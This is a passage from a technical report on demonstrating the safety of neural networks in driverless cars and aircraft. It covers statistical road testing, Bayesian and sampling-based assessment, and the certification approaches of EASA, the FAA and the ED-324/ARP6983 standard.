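| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. The distance in the last row also gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting an improvement of 5 per cent instead of 20 would take 215 billion miles.

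The 275 million miles are a minimum, and few cars would cover them without a death. A car as safe as a human driver would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing so. For an even chance, it would have to be about 4.3 times as safe. A test that tolerates some accidents is fairer to the manufacturer but longer. Both kinds of test have to be longer on roads that are already safer. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for motorways with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, where demonstrating an improvement takes 6.62 billion test kilometres. A car about twice as safe as present traffic would have a roughly even chance of passing, and would probably have about five fatal accidents during the test.

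All these figures depend on the assumptions that the failure rate per mile is constant, that the miles are independent, and that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as known, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, considers their conclusion right if accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety.

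#### What 270 million driverless miles have shown

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost the distance in the table's first row. It counts 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. That works out at about three such crashes instead of about 58. The difference is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. Kalra and Paddock's estimate runs to billions of miles because it is for detecting a much smaller difference in a much rarer event.

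But Waymo drove these miles after release, so it could not have used them in the original decision to release the cars. The miles also come from many versions of the software, which Waymo pools because dividing the data would weaken the statistics. None of the cities in the data up to December 2025 had appreciable snowfall, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo decides beforehand whether a new version is safe enough, using a safety case rather than the crash figures.

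Outsiders can make this comparison only because Waymo publishes its mileage. American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

### Simulation and accelerated testing

Miles accumulate much faster in simulation than on public roads. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, compared with just over 20 million driven on public roads. If a simulated mile counted as much as a real one, Waymo would already have exceeded the 8.8 billion miles in the table.

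When testing takes place in a simulator, however, the 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only in that simulator. A network may react differently to real images than to simulated ones, just as one reacted differently to two kinds of artificial fog in the study by Ghalan and colleagues. Driving more simulated miles does not reduce this uncertainty.

Accelerated testing needs fewer trials because it concentrates on dangerous situations. Suppose that one journey in 1,000 includes another vehicle cutting in at close range, and that the car can fail only then. If engineers stage 3,000 cut-ins without a failure, the failure rate per cut-in is at most about one in 1,000, and the rate per journey is at most about one in a million. Ordinary driving would need 3 million journeys to support the same claim. This result depends on the estimate of how often cut-ins occur, and on the assumption that other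 situations are harmless. If the car also fails when a low sun shines through trees, and engineers didn't test for that, the calculated limit is wrong.

Kalra and Paddock recommend both methods as supplements to road testing, but doubt that any combination can show that autonomous vehicles are safe before release. They therefore suggest pilot schemes, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

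### How prior evidence reduces the testing needed

The driving-distance argument assumes no knowledge of the car, but manufacturers usually have some, for instance from verifying an emergency-braking system. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can express this knowledge as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and update that distribution with the test results.

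The weakness of Bayesian inference is the choice of prior. Few assessors can honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the details they make up. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less information. In the version Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor gives a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then uses the least favourable prior compatible with that statement.

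Suppose the claim is that the rate does not exceed p, which is higher than ε. After a clean run, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. A clean run of n miles then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by about e^(n(p − ε)), so the distance needed is

n = ln(required odds ÷ prior odds) ÷ (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues take p to be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε to be a hundredth of it, so p − ε is 1.08 × 10⁻⁸. Confidence of 95 per cent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1, and needs

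n = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles without a death.

That is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require. An assessor who starts with 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles, and one who starts with 50 per cent needs 273 million, almost the same as without a prior.

The method is more practical for modest targets. If a farm vehicle is allowed one failure per 1,000 miles, and the assessor is already 90 per cent confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 miles, about 830 miles without a failure are enough.

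#### Where the prior confidence comes from

A prior of 90 per cent is a strong belief to hold before any road test, since the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on how often similar systems turned out to be free of safety faults after engineers had proved that they were. Neural networks, unlike conventional safety software, have hardly any such record, which is probably why Zhao and colleagues use a simple backup safety system without machine learning as their main example.

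A proof about a network can raise θ, but only to the extent that the assessor believes the proof covers the failures that matter and holds for the shipped system. A proof of a barrier certificate across the whole operating domain should raise θ a lot, while a proof of local robustness around 500 photographs should barely change it.

Strong prior confidence also makes failures more damaging. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles the car must have driven, if there have been 43 deaths, to support a claim that it is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. The standard calculation gives about 5 billion miles, while theirs gives 79 billion even with the 90 per cent prior. So many deaths would be very unlikely if the car were 100 times safer, which makes them strong evidence against that belief.

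#### New versions and new places

Manufacturers update their software often, and on a strict reading of the statistics, each update would restart the count of miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence carries over. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the 95 per cent claim above. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. At 99 per cent certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80 per cent another 170 million, more than version A needed. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

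For a retrained network, 99 per cent certainty is hard to justify by testing. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, a verifier that compares the old and new versions could help. A proof that their outputs never differ by more than a small amount is direct evidence that the new version is about as safe as the old one.

After fixing a fault found in testing, engineers can either restart the test count from zero or keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites older work by Littlewood and Wright showing that the second approach is more cautious.

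#### Trials that are not independent

A camera that records 30 images a second provides fewer than 30 independent trials, because neighbouring images are nearly the same. Whole journeys can also resemble each other. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined the protection system of a nuclear power plant. They concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, and derived limits that allow for doubt about that assumption.

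Without that assumption, a long run without failures may mean that the system is reliable, or only that the test inputs were easy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that an assessor needs other evidence to rule out easy inputs, and that a few failures can even help, because they show that the test was able to expose faults.

### Statistical certification of large networks

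Levy and Perl propose an approval procedure based on sampling. They point out that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe without stating an acceptable failure rate or how to measure it. In their procedure, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the network must withstand. The developer or an independent assessor then measures the network against that limit with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA.

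For a pedestrian detector, the measurement would go as follows:

1. Draw a random set of images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian.
2. Make many randomly disturbed copies of each image, for example with glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the highest score it gives to any wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and rescale them if they do not.
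5. Use the fitted curve to estimate the probability that a wrong answer's score passes a set threshold.
6. Average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

The assessor does not need the network's weights, which suits a supplier who wants to keep them secret and an authority without the staff to analyse them. The measurement also works on the finished product, with whatever rounding and compression the chip applies, so the result applies to the shipped program and not just to a mathematical function that represents it. After an update, the assessor only has to repeat the measurement. Verifiers in the 2026 contest proved properties of networks far larger than the few thousand neurons beyond which Levy and Perl call formal verification intractable, but their claim is still fair for many camera networks.

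The measured evidence comes from earlier tests of RoMA. On ACAS Xu networks, its estimates differed by less than 1 per cent from the exact probabilities, which another program had computed by dividing up the input space. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and did not finish slightly larger problems within the 24-hour limit. In a test with typing errors in text, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44 and 93.94 per cent, against true values of 94.61 and 93.84. Levy and Perl describe the steps for their case study, an emergency-braking system, but report no measured failure rate for it.

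#### Why the target of one in a billion is out of reach

Steps 5 and 6 cannot support the failure rate that Levy and Perl adopt. Suppose that the wrong-answer scores for 10,000 disturbed copies average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the threshold is 0.40. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so under a normal curve, the chance of exceeding it is one in a billion. The 3/n rule would give only 3 in 10,000 for the same test. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the highest observed score, which a check on 10,000 scores cannot confirm. If a small group of disturbances defeats the network completely, the sample may contain none of them, a danger that Levy and Perl acknowledge.

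The margin in step 6 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For n independent images, the chance that the measured average is too low by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). With a million images and 99 per cent confidence, the margin is about 0.15 per cent. Reducing the margin to one in a billion, at the same confidence, would take 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A computer processing a billion images a second would need 73 years to test them.

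The units also differ, because the target is a rate per hour and the tools measure a probability per disturbed image. At ten images a second, one failure in a billion hours is about three failures in 100 trillion images. The procedure also starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out every pedestrian whom the network misses in an undisturbed image.

If the scores do not follow a normal curve, Levy and Perl allow the developer to narrow the range of disturbances until the scores do, provided the documents state what was left out. An assessor should be as suspicious of this as of shrinking the input set until a verifier finds no violations. The procedure looks much more useful when the target is one failure in 100 and there is an independent safeguard behind the network.

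### Probabilistic verification and conformal prediction

Probabilistic verification calculates how often a network violates a property when its inputs follow a given distribution. Some tools divide the input space into boxes and compute guaranteed bounds on this frequency. Others, such as RoMA, estimate it from samples.

The first output of the two-input network from the first section exceeds 5 in one corner of the input square. If every point in the square is equally likely, the probability of this is exactly 5/288, or about 1.7 per cent. This figure is as certain as any proof, but it applies to the distribution that the engineer chose. If the machine mostly receives inputs near that corner when in use, the network could break the property most of the time.

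Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to put a margin around its next output. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and engineers have 999 test images with measured distances. They sort the 999 errors by size and find that the 950th smallest is 1.8 metres. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 95 per cent chance that it ranks among the first 950, which means the true distance is within 1.8 metres of the estimate.

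The method does not assume a normal distribution or require access to the network's weights, and Levy and Perl suggest it for future work. However, its guarantee is an average over all conditions. If 5 per cent of the images show night driving, the margin could hold for 98 per cent of daytime images but only 40 per cent of night images. With 999 images, the method also cannot guarantee an error rate below one in 1,000.

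Both methods, like the 3/n rule, assume that the data or the chosen distribution resemble future use. Conformal prediction needs a slightly weaker form of this assumption, called exchangeability, which means that the order of the test images and the new one carries no information. A new camera, the system's first winter or a change in how other drivers behave can break the assumption.

### Which questions each can answer

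| | Proof | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every input in a stated set, however rare | The average failure rate over the conditions sampled |
| What it assumes | The specification is right and the mathematical model matches the product | Test conditions resemble future use, and the trials are independent or the analysis allows for their dependence |
| Access needed | The weights and layout of the network | Only the ability to run the system and judge its output |
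| Changed conditions | Still holds for inputs in the set, whatever their frequency | No longer valid if the mix of conditions changes |

Proof is the right way to determine whether any input in a defined set can produce a particular dangerous output. It matters most when an attacker may choose the input, or when a fault would affect a whole fleet at once. Only statistics can estimate how often the complete vehicle fails in ordinary use, including failures that nobody thought to specify. Neither method can establish how the system will behave in conditions missing from both the specification and the test data.

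Proofs and testing also reduce each other's workload. In the invented example of the delivery vehicle, proofs covered 99.3 per cent of the network's decisions. Suppose engineers run 3,000 independent tests on the remaining 0.7 per cent, with each condition occurring as often as in real use, and see no failures. The failure rate there is at most about one in 1,000, so the overall rate is at most seven in a million. Testing alone would need about 430,000 trials without a failure to support that figure. For a limit of one failure in a billion decisions, the combination needs 21 million such trials instead of 3 billion. A good simulator could run that many, but the result would also depend on the simulator's realism, the exposure figures and every assumption behind the proofs.

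## How aviation authorities approve neural networks

Since 2011, aviation has had written rules for when a proof may replace a test of aircraft software. The committees that wrote them had hand-written code in mind, and the European and American authorities are still working out what to accept for neural networks. Both are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

### Assurance levels and DO-178C

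The evidence an authority expects depends on the harm a failure could do. Engineers assess each function of the aircraft and give it a design assurance level from A to E. The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software (ED-12C in Europe), and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage |
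|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

Level D requires much less than level C. It omits code coverage and tracing to low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. As the first section explained, these two parts of the standard make the least sense for a neural network. A network can therefore go through most of the existing process at level D, but runs into both problems at level C or above.

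*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) misleadingly attributes the difficulty to networks not being deterministic. A frozen network is deterministic apart from small rounding effects. The article also quotes a better explanation from a research report for EASA, the European authority, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Even in a deterministic network, nobody can identify the requirement that a given weight implements.

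### When a proof can replace a test

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a developer offer a proof as evidence in place of many tests. For a function that limits a rudder command to 10 degrees either way, a tester would try values at and around the limits, whereas a proof covers every value the input can hold. Before DO-333, Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proofs for software on the A380.

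The supplement attaches conditions:

- The notation has a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method is sound, and the developer can justify that claim.
- The developer states and justifies every assumption, including those about data ranges and the onboard computer.
- If the proof concerns the source code, the developer shows that the compiled program keeps the property.
- Some tests still run on the real computer, because a proof about code cannot reveal that the hardware differs from its description.

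VNN-LIB 2.0 meets much of the first condition for networks. The second and third are harder to meet, because most leading verifiers assume exact arithmetic. A developer would have to justify that assumption for a particular chip or add an error margin. The fourth condition would have to cover a network's quantisation and conversion as well as its compilation.

A developer who replaces tests with proofs also needs a substitute for code coverage, which only tests can produce. Under DO-333, the developer has to show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the requirements together are complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or extraneous parts. For hand-written code, the requirements are complete when they define the output for every input condition.

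Few networks could meet that test. The ten ACAS Xu properties leave most situations without any requirement, and nobody can write a complete set for a pedestrian detector. Developers often choose a network because they cannot write the rules down. Cofer (2023), of Collins Aerospace, observes that code coverage cannot reveal a network's missing requirements either. The Airbus hybrid described earlier is unusual because its lookup tables define the acceptable advice in every box it covers, so proofs about the network can come close to what DO-333 requires.

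### Qualifying the verifier

DO-330 sets out how to qualify software tools. A tool must be qualified when it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody checks its output. The five qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The strictest levels apply to tools such as code generators, which can put an error into the aircraft. A verifier can only miss an error, so it falls under TQL-4 or TQL-5.

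A verifier that only automates a check needs TQL-5. If the developer also relies on its proofs to skip other work, the verifier needs TQL-4 for software at levels A and B, but still TQL-5 at levels C and D. For example, the developer might omit a runtime check because a proof shows that the value never leaves its range.

At TQL-5, the developer has to show that the tool meets the developer's own stated needs in the setting where it will run. The evidence does not include records of how the tool was written. This makes it easier to qualify university verifiers and AI-written ones such as Vibecheck. However, qualification then depends almost entirely on testing the verifier, and tests can easily miss a false proof. Proof certificates would reduce this problem, because the developer could qualify a small checker instead of the verifier.

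EASA (2026) takes a similar position on AI-based tools in a September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

### Learning assurance in Europe

Since engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements, EASA wants them to control the process that produces the weights and to check the result. It calls this learning assurance. According to the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, the developer must show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The network must also meet its requirements, generalise to new data and be robust.

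Conventional development follows a V. Engineers work down one side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and up the other from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. Learning assurance adds a second V for the network, which turns the V into a W. The main steps are:

1. Write the network's requirements and define its operational design domain.
2. Collect data and check that they represent that domain.
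3. Train the network and freeze it.
4. Verify the trained network against its requirements.
5. Convert the network for the onboard computer.
6. Verify the converted version, then integrate it and test the larger system.

Verifiers are mainly useful at step 4, although a proof about the trained network applies to the aircraft only if it still holds after step 5. Under EASA's objective for that step, developers must document every transformation between the training and onboard environments and show that none of them degrades the network's behaviour. A later change to the onboard platform requires an analysis of which objectives to assess again.

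#### Objectives that a proof could support

EASA set out its objectives in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) quotes several of them. The table combines these with others that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe. The last column is a judgement about which evidence fits and is not part of EASA's text.

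| Objective | What the developer has to provide | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DA-07 | Validation of the requirements and the operational design domain | Mostly expert review |
| LM-04 | Quantified limits on how well the network generalises | Statistics |
| LM-06 | A conversion that does not degrade behaviour | Comparison tests, or a proof that both versions agree |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the stability of the learning algorithm | Repeated training on altered data |
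| LM-12 | Verification that the trained network is stable | Tests, or proofs over whole regions |

LM-11 concerns whether a small change to the training data makes the learning algorithm produce a very different network, while LM-12 concerns whether a small change to the trained network's input produces a very different output. Local robustness is one way to express the stability that LM-12 covers, so existing verifiers apply to it directly.

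Under LM-04, a manufacturer would need statistics even if it had a proof for every requirement, because generalisation is about average performance on new data. If a network makes errors on 1 per cent of 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99 per cent confidence that its true error rate is below about 2.5 per cent, provided the test images come from the same source as the images in future use. A robustness proof cannot give this bound, because a robust network can still classify images incorrectly.

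Of EASA's objectives, LM-12 has the wording that most favors formal proof. It requires the developer to verify "the stability of the trained model, covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD", where ODD means the operational design domain. No finite set of tests can cover a continuous domain. Christensen and colleagues, who worked on collision-avoidance safety nets, conclude that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, and cite this as a reason to research formal verification.

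EASA has also suggested a less demanding route. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), developers could divide the space of operating conditions into boxes, then assess how much data each box contains and how stable the network is within it.

Such boxes can be coarse, as in the simplified turning adviser for aircraft studied by Christensen, Köster and colleagues. Its inputs are six continuous quantities (distance, two angles, two speeds and a time) and the previous advisory, which has five possible values. Dividing each continuous quantity into ten gives 10⁶ × 5, or 5 million boxes. Each box spans 5,000 feet of distance and 36 degrees in both angles, so a single test in a box provides little evidence about the rest of it.

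A verifier could cover a whole box in one query. The fast verifier in the Airbus study processed 304,000 boxes in about 15 minutes, and at that speed 5 million would take around four hours. But the boxes here are probably larger, which tends to produce looser bounds and more inconclusive results. With 20 continuous quantities there would be 10²⁰ boxes, too many for either method.

#### Limits on what EASA will consider

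EASA sorts applications by the human's role. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work with them as a team, and level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels, which measure the consequences of failure. Issue 02 covers only levels 1 and 2.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, with no component at design assurance level A or B. A manufacturer cannot claim a lower level just because the network is one part of a larger system. Adding a runtime safeguard in conventional software may therefore make the aircraft safer, but it is not enough by itself to reduce the rigour that EASA expects for the network.

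#### The status of EASA's texts

None of these objectives was binding law when EASA published them. EASA states in Issue 02 that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". The agency can still apply the paper to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, which records how the agency will treat an unusual feature of a product.

EASA is developing formal rules. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. It is meant as a general framework that EASA can later adapt to aircraft, air traffic control and other domains.

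A second proposal was due to make those adaptations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had probably not appeared by September of that year. The September 2026 account of EASA's AI work lists the first proposal but not the second, and the agency's first two notices of 2026 concern aerodromes and environmental protection.

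EASA also published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (based on explicit rules or logic) and level 3 applications. It thus extends the guidance to systems that are harder to verify, including some that operate with no human present. The objective on the stability of the trained model has a direct counterpart in the draft, according to the comparison by Christensen, Köster and colleagues.

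### The ForMuLA study

In 2023, EASA published the results of ForMuLA, a joint project with Collins Aerospace on using formal methods in learning assurance. The project's example was a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong estimate does not immediately affect a flight.

The project applied formal methods, with supporting statistical techniques, to four tasks:

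- assessing the quality of the data
- checking that the network's output is stable
- checking its robustness
- checking that it behaves as intended

The last of these goes beyond robustness. For a bearing, engineers can state physically meaningful rules, such as the monotonicity and if-then rules described earlier.

EASA concluded that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for key objectives in Issue 02. This is the clearest sign that the agency takes such evidence seriously. But the report recommends no specific method or tool, and its stated purpose is to motivate opportunities. It does not give manufacturers general permission to replace a given number of tests with a proof.

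The choice of example also limits how widely the result applies. A bearing estimator works from sensor readings, which verifiers handle much better than camera images. EASA's concept paper includes more difficult examples, such as a visual landing guidance system and an automatic taxiing system. The agency acknowledged that the tools need further development to handle networks with many inputs.

ForMuLA contributed to a larger research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), run by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. EASA says the project aimed to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues listed formal analysis of networks among the methods still "being explored as acceptable means of compliance", along with runtime monitors and automatic generation of test data.

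### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with individual products. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it proposes to work within existing rules wherever they suffice, start with less critical functions and learn from each case. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which are frozen before use, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. Initial approvals are for learned systems only.

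When a product does not fit existing guidance, the FAA and the applicant can agree on a method in an issue paper. Collins used this process for its Recommended Cruise Level function, the altitude adviser introduced in the first section. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is level D because it only makes recommendations.

Collins first sent the FAA a white paper with three kinds of information:

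- the network's design, intended use and operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and how it trained the network
- test results on accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements

The two sides then agreed on a method for showing compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network, even though it was only part of the software. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying the work with the FAA took over a year. Ford said the function was "not a new capability" and that Collins chose it to test the approval process.

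This precedent is important but narrow. An authority has accepted that a neural network can satisfy existing airworthiness rules, but at level D the company did not have to solve the problems of low-level tracing and code coverage. In the white paper, Bezzecchi and colleagues mention test results as the verification evidence, but no formal proof. Collins may also have used proofs, but the white paper gives no reason to think that the FAA required them.

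The case-by-case method also provides little basis for a general rule. The agreement for the cruise-level adviser, for example, is a poor guide to what the FAA would accept for a camera network at level C. Another applicant may need a new issue paper and another long negotiation.

#### What the FAA wants to measure

The FAA has told industry which characteristics of a trained network it expects applicants to write requirements for and then demonstrate on the deployed system. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six. The last column again gives a judgement about the role of proof:

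| Characteristic | Meaning | Could a proof help? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement between the outputs and the expected outputs in the data | Little, since running the data is enough |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | Yes, if engineers can state the acceptable outputs |
| Expected error | The statistical error in prediction | Only with a known distribution of inputs |
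| Confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | Little |
| Sensitivity | The change in output when the input changes | Yes, by bounding it over a region |
| Data completeness | Data that cover all valid inputs | Indirectly, by finding regions where the network behaves badly |

Sensitivity is the property best suited to formal verification. Suppose a 1 per cent error in the aircraft's recorded weight must never change the recommended altitude by more than 2,000 feet. Tests can find the largest change only among the cases tried, while a verifier can bound the change over a whole range of weights, temperatures and distances. This makes it a reasonable property to try to prove for a compact network with few inputs.

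Proof also suits the FAA's general preference for evidence about the finished product, because a proof concerns the network itself. A careful development process can still produce a faulty network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency worries that the draft joint standard emphasizes the development process too much and evaluation of the deployed network too little.

The FAA is also sponsoring research on more critical uses. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report by GE researchers, applies a method called Overarching Properties to a level A function. Under that method, a developer argues that the defined behaviour is what people want, that the product behaves that way in foreseeable conditions, and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. A verifier would most naturally support the second claim.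 This research is still far from an approval. Another 2026 report in the US transport department's repository, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such applications with confidence.

### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

Manufacturers sell the same aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic, so two approval methods would be expensive. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International have been working on a joint standard since 2019. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If the European and American authorities both recognise it, it could give manufacturers an accepted way to show that neural networks meet regulatory requirements, as DO-178C does for ordinary software.

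The first edition of the standard covers only networks trained by supervised learning that do not adapt in use, at levels C and D. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the draft, states that developers must still assess the hazards of the function, and cannot use the standard if that assessment puts the function above level C. The first edition leaves reinforcement learning for a second edition.

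The draft treats the network and the data processing around it as one unit, the machine learning constituent. The processing affects which real-world values a proof about the network covers. For example, if software divides a distance in feet by 10,000 before passing it to the network, a property covering 1,500 to 1,800 feet has to cover network inputs from 0.15 to 0.18. If a programmer changes the scaling and nobody updates the property, the proof remains correct for the network but covers the wrong distances. Verifying the whole constituent would avoid this, if the verifier can handle the processing steps.

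The draft also keeps the trained model separate from its implementation. Engineers verify the trained model against its requirements, then have to preserve its performance when they implement it in the aircraft's hardware and software. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can check this only after integrating the hardware and software, not on individual items. The existing standards still apply to the individual items.

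It is less clear how much weight the draft gives to guarantees about individual outputs. According to the 2025 slides, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This definition fits statistical evidence better than proof, since a proof rules out all errors in a region of inputs. It is a poor definition of safety for any function whose rare errors cluster in dangerous situations.

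In the keynote abstract *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov (2026) predicts that formal methods "will play a large role" in putting machine learning on aircraft. Kirov works for Collins, which has invested in these methods, and so has both relevant knowledge and a stake in the prediction.

#### Delays to publication

Agreement has been slow. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and left the committee with about 1,800 comments to address. EUROCAE opened a consultation that August under a title beginning with "Process Standard", which gives some support to the FAA's complaint. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

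EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft, with publication postponed to a new target of 31 December 2026. The standard's supporting information and guidance on use cases are due by 30 June 2027, so the first manufacturers to apply it may have to do so without them.

The delay also affects EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its rules under the AI Act. Even after the standard is published, each authority will have to decide whether to recognise it and on what conditions.

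### Whether verification is required

Authorities accept proofs for hand-written software under DO-333 but do not require them. DO-333 specifies in advance what a proof may replace and what developers must show in return. Neural networks have no published equivalent.

In Europe, EASA permits formal proof and to some extent encourages it. ForMuLA tied proof to specific objectives, and a strict reading of LM-12 would be hard to satisfy without proof when the domain is continuous, but EASA has not required proof on that basis. Its September 2026 paper suggests that authorities ask how an applicant verified that a network meets its "generalisation and robustness properties", without specifying a method. In the United States, the cruise-level agreement shows that a network can go through the approval process with test results as its reported verification evidence.

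Few approvals are on record. The FAA has approved the method of compliance for the cruise-level adviser, but that does not mean it has approved every product containing the adviser. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 paper names no approved product, but it is a policy summary and might not mention one even if it existed.

A manufacturer that wants credit for proofs about a network therefore has to negotiate for it, through an FAA issue paper or an EASA Certification Review Item. The present limits give manufacturers little reason to try. Proofs would save the most work at levels A and B, where testing is most expensive, but EASA does not yet accept networks at those levels and the joint standard will not cover them. At level D, where the FAA has made its one known agreement, DO-178C requires so little testing of the code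 that a proof would replace few tests.

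## Approval rules for road vehicles, weapons and machinery

Aviation has a published rule for when a proof may replace a test, at least for hand-written software. The rules for cars, weapons and industrial machines have nothing comparable, and they differ on who decides that a system is safe enough. In Europe, a public authority approves a new type of car before anyone can buy it, whereas in the United States the manufacturer makes that decision.

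### Approval before sale and self-certification

Europe uses type approval for road vehicles. A manufacturer presents a new type of vehicle to a national authority, which checks it against technical regulations and grants an approval that covers every vehicle built to that design. Many of these regulations come from a United Nations forum under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. The EU adopts the UN regulations either as requirements for type approval or as alternatives to its own legislation (European Commission, 2025).

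Under mutual recognition, countries rely on the competence of the authority that grants the approval. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements in the draft rules on automated driving would also apply to authorities that only receive another country's approval. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the British representative replied that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval. A country could therefore rely on a safety case (the car industry's usual term for an assurance case) that its own experts have never assessed.

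In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and sell them without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test a vehicle afterwards and order a recall if it fails or has a safety defect. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, but none tests how well a computer drives. A driverless car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can comply with all of them and still drive badly. Some states add their own controls, such as the permits California requires for driverless operation.

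American law also requires these standards to be objective, which courts have taken to mean that a repeated test should give the same result. A safety case fits this requirement poorly because two competent assessors can disagree about it. A formal property fits better because anyone with the network file can repeat the check. But NHTSA would need the network's weights to do this. It usually buys its test cars from dealers, and a car bought that way would not supply the weights in a usable form.

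### The UN rules on automated driving

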